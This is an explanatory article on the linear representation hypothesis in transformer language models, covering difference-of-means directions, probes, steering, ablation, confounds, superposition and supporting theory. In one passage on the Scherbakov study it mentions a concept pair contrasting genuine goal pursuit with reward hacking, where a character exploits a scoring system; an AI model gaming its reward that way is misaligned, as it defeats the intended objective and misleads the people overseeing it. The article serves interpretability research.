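# Linear Directions for Concepts in Transformer Activations and the Difference-of-Means Method

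## What it means for a concept to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal numbers. Most research on it concerns transformer language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the concepts range from the gender of a noun to the truth of a statement. If the claim holds for a concept, a researcher can find its direction with a simple procedure called the difference-of-means method. The researcher runs the model on texts with the concept and on texts without it, averages the internal numbers for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting vector can help to detect the concept in new text, and adding it to the internal numbers while the model runs can change what the model writes.

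*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. This is risky because a direction may predict or even change a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses to represent the concept.

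### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains this process by following one token through the model. The model first converts the token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers (4,096 in a fairly small modern model). This starting vector doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

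The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector alone. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a running total builds up from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

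An activation is the vector a model computes at one token position and one layer. If the vector has 4,096 numbers, it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector whose length is ignored.

### Projection and probes

As a three-dimensional example, suppose the direction for a concept is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and a text produces the activation (2, 1, 5). The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2. This is the projection, the amount of the activation that lies along the direction. A second text with the activation (3, 4, 0) has a projection of 5, so by this measure it has more of the concept, even though its activation is shorter. Dividing the projection by the activation's length gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction, which is 1 when they point the same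 way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is about 0.37 for the first text and exactly 1 for the second.

Steering adds a vector to a running model's activations to change its output. In the same example, adding three times the direction to the first activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises its projection from 2 to 5. Directional ablation instead subtracts enough of the direction to make the projection zero. For the first activation, that means subtracting twice the direction, which gives (0.8, −0.6, 5). Both operations leave the third number unchanged.

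A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The researcher collects activations from labelled texts and adjusts the weights until the sum separates the labels as well as possible. The weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) with a cut-off at 3.5 would separate the two texts above. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model's.

### The origin in word vectors

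The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, an earlier type of language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", and adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gave a point near "queen". In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the differences between several gendered word pairs into one gender direction, measured how far the names of occupations lay along it, and removed that component from words that should be gender-neutral. Such regularities do not always hold. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

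### Three meanings of "linear"

In a talk on the hypothesis, Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called it a "piece of widely believed folk wisdom" and described soon giving up on whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three meanings:

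- Subspace: take pairs that differ only in the concept, and the differences within the pairs all lie along one line. "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept. A weighted sum of the activation's entries gives, say, the log-odds that the next word will be French and not English.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts as they were.

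"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" found that directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 can represent concepts, help detect them in text, and change the model's output. The paper defined 27 concepts by word pairs, including verb tenses, countries and their capitals, and English-to-French translations. For 26 of them, the differences within pairs lined up with the average difference much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. In another experiment, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding increasing amounts of a male-to-female vector moved "queen" to first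 place and "king" out of the top five.

These experiments all use the vectors at the model's output end, where Park and colleagues also prove that the three meanings coincide under a suitable measure of angle. Elsewhere, the meanings can easily give different directions. Park and colleagues imagine a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained to detect French in these texts can improve its score by relying partly on whatever encodes maleness. The probe detects French well on that collection, but adding its weights to an activation as a steering vector may shift the output toward men as well as toward French, so the weights may not represent French in the intervention sense. Maleness is a confound here, meaning a property that differs on average between the two sets of texts but is not the concept under study.

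In the toy model, suppose the first and third numbers of an activation both rise whenever the text is French, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the third number then identifies French text perfectly, but steering along that number has no effect on the output.

### Addition and intensity

Park and colleagues ask what a researcher can do with a direction, while Chris Olah of Anthropic has tried to specify how the activations themselves must behave. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Olah's group, called a representation linear if features correspond to directions, where a feature is roughly any property of the input that the model encodes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that this definition conflated two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now thinks only the second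 really matters. In Olah's view, researchers can adapt most interpretability work if some features turn out to need several dimensions, but if features are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board". A model could therefore represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the representation could still be linear.

The mathematical sense has two requirements. First, features combine by addition, so the activation for feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. Second, the length of a feature's vector represents its intensity, so a passage that is probably about Monday, but ambiguous, adds a shorter Monday vector than a passage that names the day. An activation is therefore a sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, in which each *W* is a feature's direction and each *x* is how strongly the feature is present.

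Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched for and found vectors that violate both requirements. In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train the models, to produce a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task when added at each of four lengths. If length represented intensity, a longer vector would only strengthen the same effect. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, and their sum steered toward a third task unrelated to either.

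An obvious objection is that a vector optimized to produce unexpected behavior should not be expected to reveal how a model stores its own concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and reasonably asks anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural than others to define the difference. Still, Hewitt grants that the constructions leave room for some directions to be truly linear. The experiments show that successful steering alone does not give a direction one fixed meaning, but they are probably better evidence of how a model's later layers can respond to an arbitrary change to its activations than of how the model encodes sentiment.

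### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Olah mentions 13 million features found in one model by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many rarely active parts. Olah guesses that there are at least a hundred times as many. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

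A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in magnitude. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which puts the angle within about one degree of a right angle. Among 100,000 random directions in that space there are about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

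Superposition causes interference between features. If a text contains one feature at strength 1, the projection onto another feature's direction will typically be about 1/64 instead of zero. These errors partly cancel, so a hundred active features produce a combined error of about 10/64, or 0.16, which is still easy to distinguish from a true value of 1. Ten thousand active features would produce an error of about 1.6, which is larger than the signal itself. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one text contains only a small share of the features the model represents.

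Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, made this precise and found another gap between storing a concept linearly and reading it linearly. Suppose there are *m* features, with at most *k* active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough to recover them. If the decoder can only take weighted sums, as a linear probe does, the number needed grows roughly with *k*² log *m*. In both cases *m* appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the difference between *k* and *k*² means that an activation can be an exact sum of feature directions even when no linear probe can recover the features from it.

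Even where probes work, the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose, in two dimensions, that the model adds (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy. Because these vectors overlap, projecting onto the cat direction gives a reading of 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) correctly gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. But it makes a poor steering vector, because adding (1, −0.75) to an activation raises the cat reading and also pushes the text away from happy. To ignore happy, the cat probe must be at right angles to the direction that stores happy, and this can turn it well away from the direction that stores cat.

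### Strong and weak forms

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong form of this hypothesis, and most later authors use the same distinction. In the weak form, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, while in the strong form they represent all, or the vast majority, that way. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding directions for many features tells us little about the rest.

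Part of Smith's argument, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A network that plays legal chess might have a direction for "knights move in an L", or it might have no direction for the rule and instead use many heuristics that never produce an illegal knight move. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith also weakened the other conclusion slightly in the comments, saying the evidence supports the claim that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of linear directions.

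The weak form, which says that some features are directions, cannot be refuted. A single well-established counterexample defeats the claim that all features are directions, but a defender of the weak form can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, concept and set of texts.

Whether a model appears to represent something linearly can depend on exactly which concept is tested. Lee and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes that classified it as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer.

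Lee and colleagues also ask authors to state whether they are claiming that a weighted sum can recover the concept from the activation or that the model's later computation uses that representation to produce its output. The Othello probes are accurate, but they establish only the first claim.

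## How a difference-of-means direction is estimated and used

Researchers can compute a difference of means for any two sets of texts, even sets that don't differ in any interesting way. The meaning of the resulting direction therefore depends on how they chose the texts and where in the model they recorded activations. To study sentiment, for example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used short film reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". The adjective and verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated").

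### The procedure

1. Write contrast pairs, which are texts that differ as nearly as possible only in the concept.
2. Choose a token position and a layer. Tigges and colleagues used the position of the adjective and computed a separate direction for each layer.
3. Run the model on every text and record the activation at that position and layer.
4. Average the activations for the positive texts, giving *μ*₊, and for the negative texts, giving *μ*₋.
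5. Subtract: *v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋.
6. Divide *v* by its length ‖*v*‖ to get a unit vector *u*.
7. Test the direction on texts that played no part in computing it. Tigges and colleagues held back 30 of their 85 adjectives, and also tested on the verbs, which had contributed nothing to the direction.

Researchers also call the result a diff-in-means or mass-mean direction, and many of them call steering with it contrastive activation addition.

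For matched pairs, the difference of the means equals the mean of the differences. If the *n* pairs have activations *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*, then (1/*n*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) = (1/*n*) Σ*pᵢ* − (1/*n*) Σ*qᵢ*. For example, suppose one pair has activations (5, 1) and (1, 0), and another has (7, 4) and (3, 1). The differences are (4, 1) and (4, 3), with mean (4, 2). The class means are (6, 2.5) and (2, 0.5), which also differ by (4, 2). Shuffling the partners would not change this result. Writing the texts in pairs is still useful because a topic or phrasing that appears in one set also appears in the other, so its contribution cancels.

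Sometimes no matched texts exist. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples with the concept. This gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of the remaining examples. If a fraction *f* of the dataset has the concept, the overall mean is *fμ*₊ + (1 − *f*)*μ*₋, and subtracting it from *μ*₊ leaves (1 − *f*)(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋), a shorter vector in the same direction. However, the effects of topic may not cancel as they do with matched texts, because the remaining examples may have a different mix of topics.

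### Which token and which layer

A ten-token sentence in a 40-layer model has 400 activations from which a direction could be estimated. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They narrowed the choice of activations with activation patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. They gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and asked whether the claim was true. Then they copied in activations, one position and one layer at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each copy moved the model toward answering "TRUE".

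The copies that mattered were over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations over the name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt probably encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore recorded activations at the statement's closing full stop, in layer 15. The word before the full stop was a worse choice because the largest differences between activations there sometimes reflected the word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

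For longer texts, researchers often average activations over tokens. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts from short stories. It skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, presumably because the opening doesn't yet show the concept, and averaged the activations over the rest.

Middle layers tend to work best. Tigges and colleagues found that directions computed from their template transferred best to real film reviews near the middle of the model. They argue that if the direction merely reflected the sentiment of individual words, one might expect the first or last layer to do best. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 21 of two somewhat deeper models. A researcher who tries every layer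 and reports the best score will overstate how well the method works, unless they choose the layer using a separate set of texts. Tigges and colleagues report the best layer for some of their results and acknowledge that many settings and small datasets create a risk of gaming their own measures.

### What the texts contrast

The direction for "positive sentiment" depends on what the positive text is compared with. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can compare "This film is wonderful" with an opposite opinion, such as "This film is awful", or with a statement that expresses no opinion, such as "This film lasts two hours".

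Tigges and colleagues' results suggest how the two directions differ. Besides sentiment, they found a direction for emotionally charged words in general. If *x* is that direction and *y* is the sentiment direction, positive words add *x* + *y* and negative words add *x* − *y*. Positive minus negative is then only 2*y*. Positive minus neutral is *x* + *y*, so adding it to an activation makes the text more emotional as well as more positive.

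Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a concept and its opposite. For one pair, genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, they specify in a sentence or two that one character works toward the intended objective while another exploits the scoring system. A language model writes a shared setting and then two stories from it, one for each concept, keeping everything else as constant as it can. Combining five languages, ten genres, ten settings and two story-writing models gives 1,000 stories per concept, for about 48 cents per pair of concepts.

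Marks and Tegmark balanced their data by hand. In their statements about cities, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones. Otherwise, a statement ending in "China" would have been more likely to be true, because China has many large cities. For statements of the form "both A and B", they made A and B each true independently with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that the whole statement was true half the time.

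### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. True statements add (2, 0) to the activation and false ones add (−2, 0), so the truth direction is horizontal. An unrelated feature is whether the statement is about Europe. Statements about Europe add (1, 3) and all others add (−1, −3). Half of the true statements and half of the false ones are about Europe. Each activation also contains random noise with variance 1 in each dimension.

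The Europe feature's contributions cancel within each class, and the noise averages out with enough statements. The class means are then (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and their difference, (4, 0), points exactly along the truth direction.

A good classifier uses a different direction. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects the difference of means for the way activations spread within a class. The covariance matrix Σ describes this spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two dimensions, and its off-diagonal entries are their covariance, which measures how much they rise together. The noise adds 1 to each variance. The Europe feature adds 1 × 1 to the first variance, 3 × 3 to the second and 1 × 3 to the covariance, so Σ = [[2, 3], [3, 10]]. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of Σ gives a direction proportional to (10, −3), about 17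 degrees from the truth direction.

With a cut-off at zero, the tilt raises classification accuracy from 92% to 97%. Along the truth direction, a true statement that is not about Europe has an average projection of 2 − 1 = 1, and noise often pushes it below zero. Along (10, −3), truth contributes 20 and the Europe feature contributes 10 − 9 = 1, so the interference almost disappears.

The classifier's direction, (10, −3), differs from the direction along which this model stores truth. Suppose a researcher scales it so that adding it to the average false statement's activation produces the same classifier score as the average true statement's. The scaled vector, (3.67, −1.10), flips the truth feature, but it also moves the Europe feature almost a fifth of the way from "about Europe" to "not about Europe".

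Marks and Tegmark make this argument against logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges on the line with the widest margin. In the example without noise, the direction perpendicular to that line is (3, −1), which is at right angles to the Europe feature and 18 degrees from the truth feature. They also prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis if both classes follow bell curves with the same spread.

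The argument holds even without a confound, since the Europe feature is perfectly balanced. It requires only that the feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, which superposition makes likely. As in Garg and colleagues' example of "cat" and "happy", the direction along which the model stores a concept differs from the direction that best reads it. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction by Σ only when classifying texts like their training data. For interventions and unfamiliar kinds of text, they use the uncorrected difference of means.

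In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the same argument on image classifiers, where they could plant a concept themselves. For example, they printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. A classifier trained on the activations predicts the label from the activation, while the direction they prefer, called a pattern, predicts the activation from the label. For a yes-or-no label, the best prediction of an activation is the mean of its class, so the pattern is the difference of means. The pattern aligned better with the true direction in all 13 layers they measured and on all three datasets, while the classifier, as expected, separated the images better. The test somewhat favors averages, because its true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept,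 but a steering vector for timestamps should reproduce exactly that change.

### When the sets are unbalanced

Now suppose that 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones concern Europe. The contributions of the Europe feature no longer cancel. Among true statements, the average contribution is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times (1, 3), which moves their mean to (2.6, 1.8). Among false statements, it is −0.6 times (1, 3), which moves their mean to (−2.6, −1.8). The difference between the means is now (5.2, 3.6), about 35 degrees from the truth direction. Collecting more data from the same source would only make the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

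Testing on held-out texts from that source will not reveal much either. A probe along (5.2, 3.6) classifies 84% of them correctly, which many researchers would consider fairly successful. On texts with the opposite imbalance, its accuracy is 35%, which is worse than guessing.

Adding texts with the opposite imbalance can also correct the error. If 20% of true statements and 80% of false ones concern Europe, the difference of means is (2.8, −3.6). Pooling equal amounts of data with each imbalance gives the average of the two differences, (4, 0), which is the correct direction.

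Marks and Tegmark did this with the word "not". In plain statements about which country a city is in, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. In the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, since the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on both sets together generalized better to other kinds of statement than probes trained on the plain statements alone. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as "closely associated", which fits true plain statements and false negated ones, had skewed the direction found from the plain statements alone.

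On the 80/20 data, however, discriminant analysis does better than difference-of-means. It gives a direction of about (7, −1), 8 degrees from the truth direction, because it gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class, and the Europe feature varies among the true statements. If every true statement and no false one concerned Europe, both methods would give (6, 6), 45 degrees off, and nothing in the data could distinguish truth from Europe.

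Something close to this happened in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which examined a task where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory items, the model was right when it answered "contradiction" and wrong when it answered "entailment", so a vector computed from its successes and failures captures which word it is about to output, and not necessarily anything about better reasoning. Principal component analysis had the same problem, so the problem came from the data rather than the averaging.

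Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound. For ten concepts, they compared examples with a natural mix of topics against an equal number of examples, about 90% of which came from one topic. Their basic vector, which is similar to the difference of means, was the mean for one concept minus the average of the means for all the concepts. In the skewed data, the vector pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine that reached 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used their knowledge of the topics to remove the topic component, the score rose to 0.583.

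They also propose a fix that needs no topic labels, called contrastive covariance steering. It measures how widely the target concept's activations spread around the common center in each direction, then subtracts the average spread of the other concepts' activations, multiplied by a chosen weight. It keeps the few directions where the remainder is largest (32 in one default setting) and projects the basic vector onto them. A topic that varies among the texts for every concept therefore gets little weight. The vector's cosine with the planted topic fell to 0.07, and its steering score on the skewed data was 0.543. The method needs examples of several other concepts, and it would presumably also discard any real part of the target concept that the others share.

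Even without a planted confound, the difference in means may combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that difference-of-means vectors often mixed different topics, and split them into component vectors that each steered toward one narrower topic. Some mixing is expected when a concept is broad, because an average over "unsafe" texts, for example, should include both violence and fraud.

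### Other ways to estimate a direction

Unlike logistic regression, two other common alternatives need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most. K-means splits the activations into two clusters and takes the difference between their centers. The table gives the angle between each method's direction and the truth direction in the balanced worked example. The last column shows how closely the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, agreed with the difference of means.

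| Method | Direction in the worked example | Angle from truth | Cosine with difference of means, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (4, 0) | 0° | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | close to (3, −1) | about 17° | 0.99 |
| PCA | about (1, 1.9) | 62° | 0.95 |
| K-means | about (1, 3) | about 71° | 0.83 |

The methods find nearly the same direction for sentiment, whereas a random direction had a cosine of 0.005 with the difference of means. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all the methods give noisy approximations of a single direction. Their template helps to explain the agreement, because its reviews share all but two words and so vary in little except sentiment. In the worked example, the Europe feature varies more than truth does, so PCA and K-means mostly find the Europe feature. Agreement between the methods is therefore good evidence that the concept dominates the variation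 in a dataset, but the methods would also agree if a confound dominated it.

PCA is also inconvenient because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a researcher needs labels to decide which end is positive. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found that a PCA vector meant to steer a model from male to female words pushed it the other way, while a vector built from activation differences worked as intended.

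Tigges and colleagues also tried distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible. The trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the difference of means. Because it was trained to change the output, a large effect on the output is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it than the same effect would be for the difference of means. Tigges and colleagues warn that the method can overfit.

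Nguyen and Leng's own method is a small change to the difference of means. A plain average gives more influence to pairs whose activations are far apart. With the differences (1, 0) and (0, 9), it is (0.5, 4.5), which points almost entirely along the longer one. Nguyen and Leng first divide each difference *dᵢ* by its length and then add:

Σ *dᵢ*/‖*dᵢ*‖ instead of Σ *dᵢ*.

In the example this gives (1, 1), halfway between the two.

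The formula can be derived by assuming that the differences, scaled to length one, follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve for directions, centered on the concept's direction *m*. The probability density of a unit vector *x* is then proportional to e^(*κ m*·*x*), where *κ* sets how tightly the vectors cluster around *m*. For several differences, the log-likelihood is a constant plus *κ* times the dot product of *m* with the sum of the scaled differences, so it is largest when *m* points along that sum.

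In two LLaMA-2 chat models, the normalized and plain versions gave very similar directions for truthfulness and for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. The derivation is therefore more useful as a justification for averaging than as an improvement on it. Normalizing gives a pair that hardly differs, perhaps because the model did not represent the contrast, as much influence as a pair that differs clearly. Unlike the plain difference, the normalized version also depends on which examples are paired together.

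### How many texts

Scherbakov and colleagues found that a direction can classify texts well with far fewer examples than a stable estimate requires. With eight stories that had the concept and eight that did not, the median direction separated held-out stories with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. (AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.) But two directions computed from separate sets of this size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories of each kind, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

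A simple model explains most of this. An estimated difference is the true difference plus sampling error, and the squared length of the error is inversely proportional to the number of texts, *n*. In a high-dimensional space, two independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true difference. The cosine between two estimates is then 1/(1 + *c*/*n*) for some constant *c*. A cosine of 0.43 at eight stories implies *c* ≈ 10.6, which predicts 0.92 at 128 stories, in line with the measurements. For two halves of 500 stories each, the model predicts 0.98, slightly below the 0.99 that Scherbakov and colleagues measured. The model also implies that a direction estimated from eight stories is about 49 degrees from the one that unlimited stories would give.

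Such a direction can still detect the concept, because its error spreads over thousands of dimensions and mostly adds a little noise to each reading. But an error of 49 degrees is large for a claim about where the model stores the concept. Nguyen and Leng's two versions agreed even with six examples, but both used the same six, so their agreement doesn't show what a different six would have given.

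The format of the texts also affects the estimated direction. Scherbakov and colleagues fed each story to the model in five formats, such as raw text or a chatbot's answer to a request for a story. The directions from different formats had average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97, which they call almost identical. That is true by comparison with random directions, but a cosine of 0.92 is still an angle of 23 degrees, which is larger than the angle between the discriminant analysis direction and the true direction in the worked example.

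The direction was validated by leaving out one language, one genre or one story-writing model at a time and testing it on the omitted stories. The median AUROC was never below 0.993. This rules out confounds tied to a particular language or story-writing model, but not those that accompany the concept everywhere. If stories about deception are gloomier than stories about honesty in every language, a direction that tracks gloom will pass the same test.

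Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real conversations and web pages for passages that scored high on each direction, and had another language model check the top 128 candidates in each collection. In every model, each of the 1,036 directions had at least one passage that clearly expressed its concept, and about nine in ten had 64 or more. Many of the accidental correlations in synthetic stories probably don't hold in real text, so this is a harder test. But they caution that a high score may still come from a nearby or correlated direction.

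### Reading, steering, ablating and patching

Reading, steering and ablation can each be written as a short formula using the unit vector *u*, and so can a fourth operation, patching. Let *u* point from negative to positive sentiment, and let *a* be an activation from the sentence "This movie was terrible".

- Reading: *s* = *u* · *a*.
- Steering: *a*′ = *a* + *αu*.
- Ablation: *a*′ = *a* − (*u* · *a*)*u*.
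- Patching replaces the projection with the one from another activation *b*, taken for instance from "This movie was great": *a*′ = *a* + (*u* · *b* − *u* · *a*)*u*.

Suppose the projection is −3 for *a* and 5 for *b*. Steering *a* with *α* = 2 raises its projection to −1, ablation sets it to 0, and patching from *b* sets it to 5.

A projection of 0 is not necessarily neutral. If projections average 9 for positive reviews and 3 for negative ones, a projection of 0 is more negative than a typical negative review. To read sentiment, researchers can first subtract the midpoint of the class means, which is 6 here, so that the sign gives the class. To ablate sentiment, they can set every projection to 6 instead of 0. This removes the differences in sentiment without moving the activations far from their usual values.

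The difference-of-means direction works particularly well for ablation. Removing the component along *v* makes the two class means identical, and no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess, according to a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that Marks and Tegmark cite. Belrose also proved that editing along this direction is optimal in a worst-case sense. In the worked example, ablating (4, 0) moves both means to (0, 0). Ablating the discriminant direction (10, −3) leaves them at about (0.17, 0.55) and (−0.17, −0.55), so a new probe could still recover some information about truth.

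Patching is the most cautious way to change an activation's value along a direction, because the new value comes from a real text. Steering can push the projection far beyond anything the model normally produces. Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing review, and the continuations grew steadily more negative without losing coherence. They say they are wary of moving activations outside their usual range, and they trust the effect partly because of their patching results.

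### How much to add

The right value of *α* depends on how long the activations are, and this varies considerably with depth and between models. If a typical activation has length 20 in one layer and 200 in another, adding a vector of length 10 is a drastic change in the first and a slight one in the second. Xenos and colleagues therefore multiply *u* by a fraction of the length of each activation they steer:

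*a*′ = *a* + *α*‖*a*‖*u*.

Scherbakov and colleagues use the average activation length for the layer, measured while the model writes ordinary answers, and try *α* = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. This shifts every token's activation in a layer by the same amount, whereas Xenos and colleagues' rule shifts longer activations more. Scherbakov and colleagues also adjust for length when they read a direction in real text, using the cosine instead of the projection so that an activation does not score high merely because it is long.

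Neither rule depends on the distance between the two classes. Marks and Tegmark scale their vectors so that, as measured by the probe, adding one moves the average false statement to the average true statement. For the difference of means, this vector is *v* before normalization. In the worked example, *v* is (4, 0), which moves (−2, 0) to (2, 0).

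## Theoretical arguments for linear directions and for difference of means

Developers train a language model only to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why the model should represent gender or truth along a line. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) says that researchers still don't fully understand why this training produces broadly useful representations at all. Most of the partial explanations for linear directions start from the last step of the model's computation, which is linear by design. The theorems about the difference of means, by contrast, hold for any labelled vectors, whether or not a language model produced them.

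### Word pairs, context pairs and the output step

After its last layer, the model compares the final activation *λ* with an output vector *γ* for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product *λ* · *γ*, and its probability is proportional to e^(*λ*·*γ*), a rule known as the softmax. Dividing one probability by another cancels the constant of proportionality, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *λ* · (*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)).

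The difference between two words' output vectors already gives the weights of a linear probe. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a given concept, these differences all point the same way. One direction then gives the log-odds for every such pair of words, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Correlations in a text dataset cannot skew this probe, because its direction comes from the words alone.

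Park and colleagues' theorem about steering starts from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that should differ in the odds of a female next word but not in the odds for unrelated concepts. Suppose the differences between the final activations of all such pairs point in one direction, *s*. They prove that *s* has a positive dot product with the word direction for gender and a zero dot product with the word direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding a positive multiple of *s* to *λ* therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged. Language can vary independently of gender because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot vary independently of each other, since no word is both the French and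 the Russian translation.

So word pairs give probes and context pairs give steering vectors. But Park and colleagues assume that the differences are parallel and do not explain why they should be. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems also apply only to the final activation, whereas researchers usually steer in the middle layers.

### Angles that training does not determine

Suppose the output vectors for two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (2, 3). The scores are 2 and 3. If we change the second output vector to (1, 1) and the activation to (2, 1), the scores are still 2 and 3, so the probabilities are the same, but the angle between the output vectors has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees.

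Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every final activation by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of *A*. But the cosine between two concept directions can change with *A*, so it may be partly an accident of training.

Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a generalized dot product, that puts independently variable concepts at right angles. They call it the causal inner product:

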